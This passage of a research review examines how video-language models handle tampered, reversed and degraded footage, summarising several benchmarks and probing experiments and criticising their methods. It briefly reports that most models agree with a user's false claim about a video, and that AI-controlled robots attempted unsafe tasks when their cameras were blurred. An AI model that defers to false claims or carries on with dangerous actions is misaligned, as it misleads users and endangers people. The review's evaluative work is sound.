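The table shows what should happen to a model's correct answers after several edits to the corridor clip.

| Edit | Question | Answer before | Answer after | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two people's seconds | How many people come out? | Two | Two | No |
| Swapping the two people's seconds | What colour is the man's jacket? | Grey | Grey | No |
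| Swapping the two people's seconds | Who leaves first? | The woman | The man | Yes |
| Blacking out the empty second at 0:17 | Who leaves first? | The woman | The woman | No |
| Blacking out the woman's second | Who leaves first? | The woman | None | Yes, to an abstention |
| Cutting out the woman's second | How many people come out? | Two | One | Yes |

A model that repeated all its original answers would be right on three of the six pairs and wrong on the other three. If a tester scored all six against the old answers, the model would appear to have perfect retention. The tester should instead calculate answer retention only on the three pairs where the correct answer stays the same, and separately count how many of the other three answers the model updates correctly. This model would score three out of three on the first measure and zero out of three on the second. A model that changed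 its answer whenever a clip looked unusual could do well on the second measure but would lose marks on the first.

A model that correctly changes its answer after a clip is edited shows that it uses the footage. But an answer that matches the edited clip can still be wrong about what happened in the corridor that was filmed.

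## Why models describe altered footage as if it were normal

Sethuraman and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons why a model describes altered footage as if it were normal. In an encoding failure, the model's internal representation of the video never contains the relevant evidence. In a prior override, the representation contains the evidence, but it is outweighed by the model's prior, which is what the model expects from its training or the wording of the prompt before it uses the footage.

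In one example, a clip of a burning candle runs backwards, so the wax builds up, yet the model describes a candle melting. The model may have failed to detect the direction of the change, or it may have detected it but still written what candles normally do. The first problem would require a better encoder or different training. In the second case, adjusting the later stages of the language model could recover that information.

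The REVEAL benchmark has five tests. Two check for encoding failures by asking about camera movement and about scenes spread over several frames. In the other three, the footage conflicts with a user's false claim, the wording of a question or the usual course of events. The 12 models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and include Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and eight models from the Qwen family. The test on the usual course of events covered all 12, but the one on scenes spread over several frames covered only five.

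### Changes within a frame and changes over time

The test closest to tampering detection uses videos of everyday activities at home. Sethuraman and colleagues altered the picture in some videos by tinting it for 8 to 12 seconds, pasting in a car, bus or aeroplane, or adding visual noise. In others, they altered the sequence of frames by shuffling five seconds of footage, cutting out 8 to 10 seconds, or mixing in scenes from another video.

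| | Alterations within the picture found (%) | Alterations over time found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3 | 2.9 |

Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters nearly tripled Qwen2.5-VL's score on changes within the picture but did not improve its score on changes over time. After asking the models for a description and for any anomalies, the testers also hinted at what to look for by asking a question that fitted the type of edit. For cuts and shuffles, the question mentioned "reverse motion, shuffled/duplicated frames, or abrupt cuts".

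Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies. It gave full marks for a clear identification and half marks for a vague or partial one, but the published figures count both as correct. Counting both can only raise the scores, so it makes the high scores less certain but doesn't explain the low ones. The high scores are also harder to trust because the paper reports no results for unaltered clips, so readers can't tell how often Gemini 2.5 Pro would have reported strange colours or noise in a normal video.

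A model can detect a green tint or a bus in a kitchen from a single frame, but it has to compare frames to detect a cut or a shuffle. The gap between the columns could therefore come from models being poor at comparing frames as well as from their strong expectations.

Sparse sampling probably isn't the main cause. The open models received 64 frames, or about one per second in a one-minute video. Cutting 8 to 10 seconds would make one gap between frames roughly ten times as long as the others. People found nearly all of these edits, so most must have left visible traces, unlike the clean cut in the empty corridor.

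### Filling in a missing action

In another test, Sethuraman and colleagues removed a key action from each of 100 first-person videos. Models had to choose from four options the sequence of actions still visible, and separately describe the clip in one sentence without guessing at missing steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 70% right on multiple choice but only 38% on the descriptions. People scored 82% and 78%.

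Seven of the 12 models scored between 19% and 32% on the multiple-choice task. Guessing on 100 questions would usually give between 17% and 33%, so these scores are no evidence that the models followed the sequence at all.

Sethuraman and colleagues attribute Gemini's drop from 70% to 38% to the difference between recognising a sequence and holding back an expected continuation. The judge's instructions may account for part of the drop. The judge is told to fail a summary that omits any detail in the reference description, including an intention or a transition, even if the summary never mentions the removed action. Scoring summaries of the uncut videos would show how often this happens when nothing has been removed. Strict marking is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though, since people lost only four points between the two tasks.

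If models do fill gaps this way, it matters when someone has cut footage to hide something. The expected continuation is usually innocent, so the model would describe an ordinary action in place of what was removed.

### Reversed videos

REVEAL includes reversed videos but gives no separate score for them. In one published example, water flows from a cup back up into a beaker, and neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5-nano reports anything odd.

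Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, provide the missing figures. They showed models 212 three-second clips, each played forwards and backwards, and asked for the direction. The clips show things like falling objects, explosions and people cutting something up. The paper reports accuracy A and an F1 score F for the answer "backward". With equal numbers of forward and backward clips, these give the share r of reversed clips that a model recognised:

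r = F(1 − A) / (1 − F)

| | Accuracy (%) | Forward clips right (%, calculated) | Reversed clips right (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.2 | 98 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1 | 66 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.9 | 77 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 56.1 | 96 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 89 | 16 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o answered "forward" for almost every clip, so they missed five out of six reversed clips while still scoring just over 50% overall. GPT-4.1 was only four points more accurate than GPT-5 but recognised more than three times as many reversed clips.

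People tend to judge clips as playing forward too. In the psychology study that supplied the clips, participants mistook 39% of reversed clips for normal ones. Matta and colleagues then removed back-and-forth movements and other clips on which people disagreed, so the human score of 89.2% was measured on a set chosen partly because people find it easy.

GPT-4.1 improved only slightly when given more frames, from 57.3% at two frames per second to 60.6% at 30, which was every frame in the clip. More reasoning didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 61.1% on its lowest reasoning setting and 58.7% on its highest, a difference that could be chance.

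A model's wrong answers can also show a bias toward the usual order of events. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) tested seven open models on 95 reversed clips with ordinary multiple-choice questions. For six of the models, 59% to 75% of errors matched the correct answer for the forward clip, compared with about 37% if the errors had been random. When a reversed clip showed a building coming apart, models answered that it was "being constructed". Similarly, *ArrowGEV* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B is asked to find the moment someone opens a door, it still marks a moment in the reversed video, where the door only closes.

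Such errors show that priors shape the answers, but they don't distinguish between the two explanations. A model that never detected the direction would also give the forward answer, because it would have only its prior to rely on.

### Reordered and blank videos

Cooking follows a familiar order, so it is a good way to test whether models answer from the question alone. Sethuraman and colleagues rearranged the steps in cooking videos and asked models which step came first, which came last or what the whole order was. One answer option matched the rearranged video and another matched the original recipe. They then asked similar questions about a black screen and unrelated videos, with "cannot determine" as one of the four options.

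| | Reordered video (%) | Ten seconds of black (%) | Unrelated video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9 | 100 | 96.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 9.3 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5 | 56.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0 | 14.9 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.4 | 15.6 | 23.0 |

Across the three conditions, the original recipe accounted for 56% to 70% of each model's errors. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have accounted for a third.

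Gemini 2.5 Pro usually recognized when a video had nothing to do with the recipe, so its results don't fit a simple account in which it relies on the question and ignores the video. Yet it named a cooking step for more than 90% of the black screens, and its accuracy fell to 1.0% with 45 seconds of black. Sethuraman and colleagues suggest that a growing number of empty visual tokens makes the model rely more on the prompt, but they call this speculation.

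The wording of the question also affects the answer. Given a black video and an open question about what was happening, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reported that nothing was visible, but it named an action when the prompt listed some. A black second in the corridor clip is a milder case because the other frames do show something, but "Who leaves the room first?" similarly implies that the footage shows someone leaving.

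A confident user can have a similar effect. In another test, the prompt contained a false statement about the video from someone who claimed to have studied it carefully, and the model had to agree or disagree. People rejected 89.6% of these statements and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%, but the other ten models tested rejected only 25.5% to 48.1%. The test included no true statements for comparison, so some models may agree with most statements, true or false. Either way, telling a model that a recording is complete and unedited would probably make it less likely to report cuts.

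### Scenes spread over several frames

The masked-frame test described earlier spreads strips of the picture over successive frames without destroying any of it. The test is meant to isolate a failure to combine frames. The table gives results for 196 questions about events. In the first three columns, models could answer "cannot determine".

| | Original video (%) | Masked video (%) | Correct answers kept (%) | Kept when a choice was compulsory (%) |
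|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 92 | 97 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 8 | 11 | 51 |
| GPT-5-nano | 57 | 19 | 35 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 43 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Gemini's score in REVEAL fell from 74% to 8%, but when it had to choose an answer, it kept about half of its correct answers (last column). Much of the fall therefore came from Gemini declining to answer, which is reasonable for a model that can't piece the strips together. Gemini had lost much of the scene, but it wasn't describing the masked video as if it were normal.

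Even when they had to choose from listed options, the open models answered only 2% to 6% of questions correctly. Random guessing would beat 6% unless the questions had more than 16 options. Some replies may not have named an option, in which case the low scores partly reflect a failure to follow the answer format.

People have an advantage here that comes mainly from vision rather than reasoning. When strips alternate quickly, human vision briefly retains each one and blends them into a picture, while a model receives separate stills. In a smaller trial with 25 videos, people scored 100% or close to it on most versions with vertical strips, but only 20% when the strips were horizontal. Participants in the main comparison had also answered each question on the original video first, and may have remembered some answers despite a break. The paper gives the size of that comparison as 25 questions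 in the main text but as the full set in the appendix.

The models' frame limits are a further problem, because masking multiplies the number of frames by four. With 24 of 128 strips visible at a time, it takes six masks to show the whole picture. If a model took every 75th frame of a video that cycled through the six masks, it would receive only two of them, and so at most 48 strips. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the limits differ, but point out that Gemini did badly even at 24 frames per second.

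They also tried to answer the objection that masked video is so unlike ordinary footage that any model would fail on it. They cut still images into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another, as a four-frame video, or together in a two-by-two grid. Answering the questions required information from more than one quarter, for example when a word was split across them.

| | One after another (%) | Together in a grid (%) |
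|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 48 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2 | 49 |

This makes it unlikely that frame limits are the whole problem, because four frames fit within any of them. It is weaker evidence against the objection about unfamiliar input. The paper describes the grid in one passage as the four masked frames side by side and in another as "one full image". If the quarters were joined in their proper places, the grid was the original picture, and models may have done better because it looked normal again.

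*Time Blindness* (2025) goes further, using videos in which every frame looks like noise and words or shapes appear only in the changes between frames. But we can't assume that people find such tests easy. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), more than half of the models scored below chance at putting frames in order, but people also did poorly.

### What happens inside the Qwen models

To find out where the evidence gets lost, Sethuraman and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model whose internal values can be inspected. Its encoder first merges the frames in pairs. The researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to other tokens when it updates a given token. In a four-frame test, no attention passed between the two pairs in any of the encoder's 32 layers.

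In another test, a coloured line ran from one pair of frames into the other, and the model had to say which points it connected. The model never found the connection, even when the line was ten pixels wide, but it succeeded when both ends lay in the same pair. Each test ran five times with randomness switched off, so the five identical results provide little more evidence than one.

This barrier is a good explanation for the failure to reassemble strips, but not for missed cuts, because the language model that follows the encoder attends to all the frames. In the same experiments, the language model correctly related whole objects that appeared in different frames. Comparing a person's position before and after a cut is closer to that task than to tracing a broken line.

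To look for evidence of overrides, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a model's internal values. If a probe succeeds, those values contain the property in an easily readable form. One probe classified videos as forward or reversed, and another classified them by which of four camera movements they showed.

| Stage of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direction of time (%, chance 50) | Camera movement (%, chance 25) |
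|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 73.1 | 39.3 |
| Projector | 71.3 | 37.8 |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2 | 36.1 |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9 | 37.4 |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4 | 32.8 |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0 | 34.2 |

Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the direction of time is encoded and then overridden between layers 9 and 18, while camera movement is never encoded. The claim about camera movement is too strong. With 320 test videos, its accuracy of 39.3% is about six standard errors above chance. After the correction for guessing, camera movement scores 0.12 at layer 26 and the direction of time scores only 0.06, so camera movement is the easier of the two to read by the end.

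The encoder's 73.1% also needs careful interpretation, because that probe received the features of all the frames in sequence and could compare them itself, for instance by learning that a glass is fuller in later frames. The encoder didn't need to represent direction, and it had little means of doing so without attention between frame pairs. The fall within the language model is better evidence, since the same kind of probe read the same token at each layer. But the information may have moved to other tokens, such as those of the question, or into a form that a linear probe can't read.

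*Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found no trace of direction in the same encoder. Its probe was more flexible than a linear one but scored 50.7%, which is chance. Han and colleagues trained the probe on one collection of videos and tested it on Matta and colleagues' clips, whereas Sethuraman and colleagues drew their training and test videos from the same pool. A probe can pick up clues that work only within one pool, perhaps including traces left by saving the reversed copies. If Han and colleagues' result is the better guide, Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes reversed videos as normal because of an encoding failure, and REVEAL's clearest example of an override is not an override.

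Rahman found another pattern in newer models. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a probe for frame order scored 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.84 by layer 20, so the information built up in the layers where REVEAL found it fading. The results are compatible because the probes measured different things. A model can encode which frame came first without encoding that the event runs backward.

Rahman also reversed the frames of a clip but left the internal numbers that mark their positions in the original order. When asked which way something moved, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the answer that matched the reversed frames in 65% of cases. Molmo2-8B, another open model, did so in 8% and gave the forward answer in 67%. Editing a file can't create this mismatch, because a model numbers the frames as they arrive. But the experiment shows that models with similar scores can work out order in different ways, so an explanation of one model's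 errors may not apply to another.

REVEAL claims only that the mechanism found in Qwen is enough to cause the failure in models open to inspection, not that it also operates in closed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano show similar failures, but outsiders can't examine their encoders.

A final experiment used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how much the footage influences the next word of the reply. Replacing a real video with random noise changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-word probabilities by 1.98 for an open question, but by only 0.10 for a question that suggested the answer. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the video had almost no effect in the second case. But their example of a suggestive question was multiple choice, and a reply that has to begin with one of four letters has less room to change than a free description. A neutral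 multiple-choice question would have been a fairer comparison.

### Remedies and newer models

Training on reversed clips isn't enough by itself to teach a model to recognize them. Matta and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on up to 5,000 labelled examples, and accuracy stayed near 50%. The models answered "backward" more often, but not for the right clips.

Han and colleagues got much further by changing the encoder and projector as well. Their encoder compares frames directly, and their projector shrinks each frame but keeps all the time steps. On Matta and colleagues' clips, this model scored 50.7% without training on direction and 98.1% with it, compared with 89.2% for humans. A common type of projector, which condenses the whole video into a fixed set of tokens, left accuracy close to chance even with a good encoder.

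Accuracy on other tests rose modestly, by up to 6.0 points on a test of direction in descriptions and up to 1.3 on a broader test of temporal understanding. On Video-MME, the model with the 98.1% score reached 45.9%, compared with 65.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was trained on far more data. The method can teach a model to notice reversal, but the resulting model isn't a replacement for a general one.

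*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) also points to the encoder. It measures how far each encoder's representation of a video shifts towards the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling, when the video is reversed. V-JEPA encoders, which learn by predicting missing parts of a video's representation, scored 2.4 times as high as one other encoder and nine times as high as another.

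In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) instead reward a model during training for interpreting forward and reversed versions of a clip differently. They report gains of more than 20% at best on their own benchmark and more than 10% on standard ones. Like the training on shuffled copies described earlier, this reward could teach a model to change answers that should stay the same, such as the colour of a jacket.

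All of these methods target the order or direction of events. A model that recognises reversed motion may not notice that a second of footage is missing, because the remaining footage still runs forward.

REVEAL's scores may also be out of date for the newest systems, since GPT-6.1 Sol did well on Feng and colleagues' test of event order. Liu and colleagues tested models on very brief events in unedited video. Increasing the frame rate from one to eight frames per second raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 26.9% to 36.3% and GPT-5.4's from 20.4% to 29.8%. Some of the newer models' errors therefore come from missing frames rather than priors, but most remained at eight frames per second.

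Higher scores on ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence that models have stopped describing altered footage as normal. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the frames on 51 benchmarks and found that Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B kept a median of 96% of their accuracy. On six of 15 benchmarks presented as tests of temporal reasoning, models kept more than 90% of their accuracy. A new model could gain many points on such benchmarks without getting any better at noticing a cut or a reversal.

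## What tests with rain, blur and transmission errors show

Corruption testing measures how rain, blur and other degradation affect a model. Researchers apply a fixed set of degradations to clean images or videos, often at several strengths called severities, and keep the questions and answer key the same.

ImageNet-C established the approach in 2019 by testing image classifiers with graded noise, blur, weather and compression effects. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) extended it to models that find videos from a written description, using 18 kinds of visual change at five severities each.

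### PVRBench

*Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) introduced PVRBench, a benchmark with over 9,000 videos and about 51,000 questions. Its twelve disturbances fall into four groups: lighting (dusk, night, overexposure and shadow), camera motion (shifting, zooming and rotation), occlusion by fixed or moving objects, and weather (fog, rain and snow). Software fits each disturbance to the scene and keeps it consistent from frame to frame. The videos show indoor rooms and flights over cities, and many questions are about routes, positions and distances.

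There are probably far fewer than 9,000 separate recordings. The two source collections contain 1,547 and 288 videos, or 1,835 in total. One clean version of each video plus one for each group of disturbances would make 9,175.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Disturbed accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Loss as a share of clean accuracy (%) | Reasoning, clean (0–5) | Reasoning, disturbed (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
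| Gemini-3-Pro | 62 | 55 | 7 | 11 | 3.91 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 51 | 8 | 14 | 3.82 | 3.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 44 | 9 | 17 | 3.65 | 3.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57 | 45 | 12 | 21 | 3.64 | 3.07 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 36 | 27 | 9 | 25 | 3.01 | 2.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51 | 33 | 18 | 35 | 3.41 | 2.55 |

The paper's headline loss of up to 35% is a share of clean accuracy, not a drop in percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and VideoLLaMA2 both lost nine points, but VideoLLaMA2 looks considerably more fragile in relative terms because its clean accuracy was lower. Occlusion reduced accuracy the most for every model tested.

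GPT-4o produces the reasoning scores by rating a model's written reasoning for fragility, consistency, belief, recovery and attention. The averages in the table leave out fragility, the only measure on which a low score is good. GPT-4o also considers whether the reasoning shows awareness of the disturbance. This is the closest PVRBench comes to testing detection, but it doesn't score it separately. Reasoning scores and accuracy fall roughly together, so it is hard to tell how much the reasoning scores add.

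### Training a model to give the same answer

He, Boo and Yoon also propose a training method called ROVA. The model answers each training question twice, once with a clean video and once with a disturbed copy. It receives rewards for answering correctly, using the required format and giving consistent replies to the two versions. Agreement on the answer has a weight of 0.7, and agreement in the reasoning has a weight of 0.3. The model also judges the difficulty of training examples, skipping the easy ones and saving the hardest for later.

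Training with ROVA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on disturbed videos from 33% to 47%, and its accuracy on clean videos from 51% to 53%. It also helped with disturbances left out of training. A version of Qwen3-VL trained only on weather and occlusion scored 52.9% on videos with camera shake, versus 45.4% after training on randomly placed blocks. But the same kind of software produced the training and test disturbances, so these gains don't show that the models would be more accurate in real rain.

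ROVA has a more serious drawback for tampered footage. Besides adding rain or shadow, the software shuffles the frames of the disturbed copy. The model still earns the agreement reward for repeating its original answer, even when the new order makes that answer wrong. Liang and colleagues' training on shuffled copies instead makes the original answer less likely. Neither method teaches a model to tell which questions depend on frame order, though either can raise scores on a suitable test.

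### GRAPE-Bench

In November 2026, a different team, He and colleagues, released GRAPE-Bench, which has one set of artificially degraded videos and one of real footage. Each video comes with three questions of increasing difficulty. In one example, the easiest question is whether a car stopped for a red light, and the hardest is how many vehicles were waiting at the start.

The artificial set has 32,523 questions. Driving videos are altered to show rain, snow, night or fog, and videos of daily life have one of eight other degradations. The table shows average results for 23 open models.

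| Degradation | Clean accuracy (%) | Degraded accuracy (%) | Average loss (points) | Range across models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass occlusion | 80.8 | 60.6 | 20.1 | 15.3–24.2 |
| Defocus | 81.6 | 67.5 | 14.1 | 10.8–19.4 |
| Low bitrate | 80.6 | 69.6 | 11.0 | 8.0–14.7 |
| Wet lens | 82.1 | 71.5 | 10.6 | 7.7–12.7 |
| Underexposure | 80.7 | 71.1 | 9.6 | 6.5–14.8 |
| Snow | 70.9 | 61.4 | 9.5 | 6.4–11.9 |
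| Rain | 72.0 | 63.2 | 8.9 | 6.1–12.0 |
| Fog | 72.3 | 63.6 | 8.7 | 5.0–12.6 |
| Motion blur | 80.6 | 73.5 | 7.1 | 4.5–9.9 |
| Night | 72.1 | 65.7 | 6.4 | 4.5–9.4 |
| Overexposure | 81.6 | 75.9 | 5.7 | 4.3–7.0 |
| Bit errors | 80.7 | 76.4 | 4.4 | 2.9–6.4 |

Across all questions, individual models lost between 7.8 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy when the videos were degraded. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3.5 model, accuracy on degraded videos rose from 56.0% to 80.3%, but the loss shrank only from 10.4 to 7.9 points.

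Glass occlusion simulates dirty or obscured glass with translucent patches, blur and tint. For bit errors, the software damages the encoded video and then saves whatever a player can still decode. He and colleagues tested each degradation at only one severity, so the gap between the 20.1-point loss from glass occlusion and the 4.4-point loss from bit errors doesn't show that transmission errors are harmless. A worse connection could have lowered scores more than a lightly smeared window.

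The losses also leave answer retention uncertain. With glass occlusion, it could be anywhere from 51% to 75% for the models together.

It is also unclear how much of the loss is due to the models themselves. If a smear hides the object needed to answer a question, nobody could answer it from the footage, but the answer key still lists the original answer. Human scores on the degraded videos would help separate missing evidence from poor use of the evidence that remains, but He and colleagues report none.

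Glass occlusion lowered scores most on the easiest questions, by 27.1 points compared with 14.0 on the hardest. Damaged footage can therefore impair even basic judgements. These judgements aren't necessarily more sensitive to damage, though, because models have more correct answers to lose on easy questions.

### Real rain, snow, night and fog

The real set contains 572 driving clips, nearly all recorded in rain, snow or fog or at night, with 1,716 questions. Each question has four options. Here He and colleagues also tested six commercial models and Kimi K3, a very large open one. These are some of the results, in per cent:

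| Model | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3 | 86.9 | 86.5 | 94.0 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 84.7 | 93.7 | 86.4 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 83.7 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 93.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.7 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 93.3 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 92.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (open) | 81.9 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 89.3 | 83.2 |
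| Grok 4.7 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 77.3 | 91.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.1 | 61.8 | 61.4 | 72.3 | 62.8 |

The best models correctly answer many questions about clips filmed in bad weather. But the real clips have no clear-weather versions, so nobody can calculate how much the weather lowered the scores. Scores in fog may be high only because those clips had easier questions.

Small differences in the ranking are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5.5 by about 24 questions. The commercial models and Kimi K3 received at most 32 frames per clip, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next received about two frames per second, or 60 for a 30-second clip.

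The overall score can also hide a weakness in basic judgements. Kimi K3 beats Qwen3.8-Flash-Next overall but scores lower on the easiest questions, at 86.7% compared with 89.5%.

### Why the rankings reverse

Some models beat a rival in artificial weather but do worse than it in real weather. He et al. highlight two open models of similar size, Gemma 4-31B and Cosmos-Reason2-32B. How the two compared on the clean driving videos, before the software added weather, can also be calculated from the paper's figures. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where it trails.

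| Condition | Clean originals (calculated) | Artificial condition | Real condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +2.9 | +5.6 | −7.4 |
| Snow | +2.3 | +3.4 | −5.2 |
| Night | +3.9 | +6.9 | −7.0 |
| Fog | +3.3 | +7.0 | −5.3 |

Gemma also leads on the clean originals, so unrealistic rain can't be the whole reason for the reversal. The real-weather and artificial-weather sets use different scenes, and people wrote or revised the questions for the real set, while software generated nearly all of those for the artificial set. He et al. attribute the reversal to these broader differences. MiniCPM-V 4.5 and the smaller Cosmos-Reason2 show the same pattern. MiniCPM leads by 1.1 to 3.2 points on the clean originals and by 0.5 to 3.7 in artificial weather, but trails by 4.3 to 12.0 in real weather.

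The reversals involve models with fairly similar scores. Across all 23 models, overall accuracy on the artificial set correlates at 0.87 with overall accuracy on the real set, so models that do well on one usually do well on the other. But accuracy on the clean originals predicts the real scores about equally well, with a correlation of 0.88. Adding artificial damage therefore made the test harder but no better at predicting which models would do well in real bad weather.

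This is a reason to be cautious about tampering tests that use software to make the edits, as MVTamperBench does. A model that leads on scripted cuts and black screens may not lead on recordings that someone has altered by hand, compressed and uploaded. If the ranking did change, the edits might not be the reason, because the scenes and questions would probably differ too. To find out, a tester would also need the models' scores on the unaltered originals of those recordings.

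### Training on artificial damage

Artificially degraded video may be more useful for training models than for ranking them. He et al. trained Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about degraded videos and tested it on the real driving clips, none of which were in the training data. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, averaged over three training runs. It improved in all four conditions and at all three levels of difficulty, with the largest gain, from 69.9% to 75.4%, on the hardest questions.

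In another version, the model wrote short reasoning before each answer. A frozen copy of the model, given the clean video and the correct answer, then scored each step. This version reached 80.4% on the real clips, compared with 78.1% for ordinary training on written reasoning.

Part of the gain may come from learning the style of the questions rather than from seeing damaged footage. The training questions have the same multiple-choice format and levels of difficulty as the test, and a good part of the improvement came within the first 3,000 of them. Training a model on the same questions with the clean videos would show how much the damage itself contributed, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

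Training too hard on artificial damage can also reduce accuracy on real footage. At the highest learning rate (the largest adjustments at each step), extending training from half a pass through the data to two passes raised accuracy on held-out artificial videos from 85.7% to 87.4%. But accuracy on the real clips fell from 77.8% to 75.0%, below that of the untrained model. With a much lower learning rate, two passes gave almost the same accuracy on artificial videos, 87.3%, but 81.8% on the real clips. A developer who looked only at the artificial scores would have missed the advantage of the lower rate. The same could happen with a model trained to spot scripted edits.

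### Severity and difficulty

PVRBench and GRAPE-Bench don't show how accuracy changes as damage gets worse. *VLM-RobustBench* measures this for still images, using 42 distortions at three severities and seven that are either on or off, such as flipping the picture. The paper's first version covered 11 open models, and the ICML 2026 version covers 15, including GPT-5.4-mini.

How a distortion looks to a person is a poor guide to its effect on a model. Glass blur disturbs the fine arrangement of neighbouring parts of the picture. On MMBench, whose questions mostly require the picture, the mildest glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, while heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL families' scores by less than one point. Glass blur became less harmful as its severity rose. For the Qwen models, the loss fell from 7.0 points at the lowest severity to 4.1 at the highest.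 Enlarging the image caused the largest losses, up to 34 points.

*VLM-RobustBench* concludes that severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This is true when comparing different distortions, because "low" blur and "high" compression have no common scale. Within a single distortion, severity is a better predictor than the paper suggests. On MMBench, the loss failed to rise steadily with severity in 30% of cases. If severity made no difference, that figure would be about 83%, because only one of the six possible orders of three unequal losses rises steadily.

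On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions, the figure was 56%. Removing the image lowered the models' scores by only 11.9 points there, compared with 46.7 on MMBench, so distorting the image could do less damage. With 532 questions in the sample, a difference of one point is about five answers, and chance can easily change the order.

To allow for such differences, *VLM-RobustBench* divides each loss by what the image contributes:

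relative corruption error = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on distorted images) / (accuracy on clean images − accuracy with no image)

A five-point loss is 10% of the image's contribution to a model's score if the image adds 50 points, but half of it if the image adds only 10. The same calculation would suit tampering tests on videos, where models can often answer from the question alone.

A tampering edit that a person would hardly notice could therefore cause more errors than an obvious one. A test should vary the strength of each edit separately and not assume that one second of black is as severe as one second of blur.

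### From degradation to tampering

Tampering tests can use the same method as corruption tests, but their results are harder to apply to tampering, mainly because rain and blur aren't aimed at the evidence needed to answer a question.

Suppose a poor connection blacks out one randomly chosen second of the 20-second corridor clip. A model that answers correctly unless it loses the second with the woman would fail one time in 20, so its average accuracy would fall by only five points. Someone who wanted to hide the woman would black out that second every time, and the model would always fail.

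Unlike content-changing edits, degradation also usually leaves the right answer unchanged, so a tester can reasonably reward a model for giving the same answer as it did on the clean footage. But corruption tests sometimes include edits that can change the right answer. *VLM-RobustBench* flips images and inverts their colours without changing the answer key, although a flip can swap left and right and inversion can turn a white car black. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be accurate descriptions of the altered picture.

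A model's performance can also stay stable when it doesn't notice changes to the footage. In Schiappa and colleagues' retrieval tests on one dataset, models kept between 88% and 103% of their clean performance when the researchers reversed, shuffled, froze or resampled frames. With visual noise, they kept only 22% to 81%. Someone tampering with a video might reverse or shuffle its frames, but a model can find "a man playing guitar" without knowing their order.

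Rain or a dirty lens usually affects most of a clip, so it will appear even when a model receives only eight frames, whereas a one-second edit can fall between those frames.

A model may carry on when it can't see enough, a problem that degradation and tampering share. In *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, Antipov (November 2026) reported on robot tests by Robocurve in which AI models attempted unsafe tasks far more often when their camera images were blurred. Blur had almost as much effect as altering the images to make dangerous objects look harmless.

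## Footage edited or generated with AI

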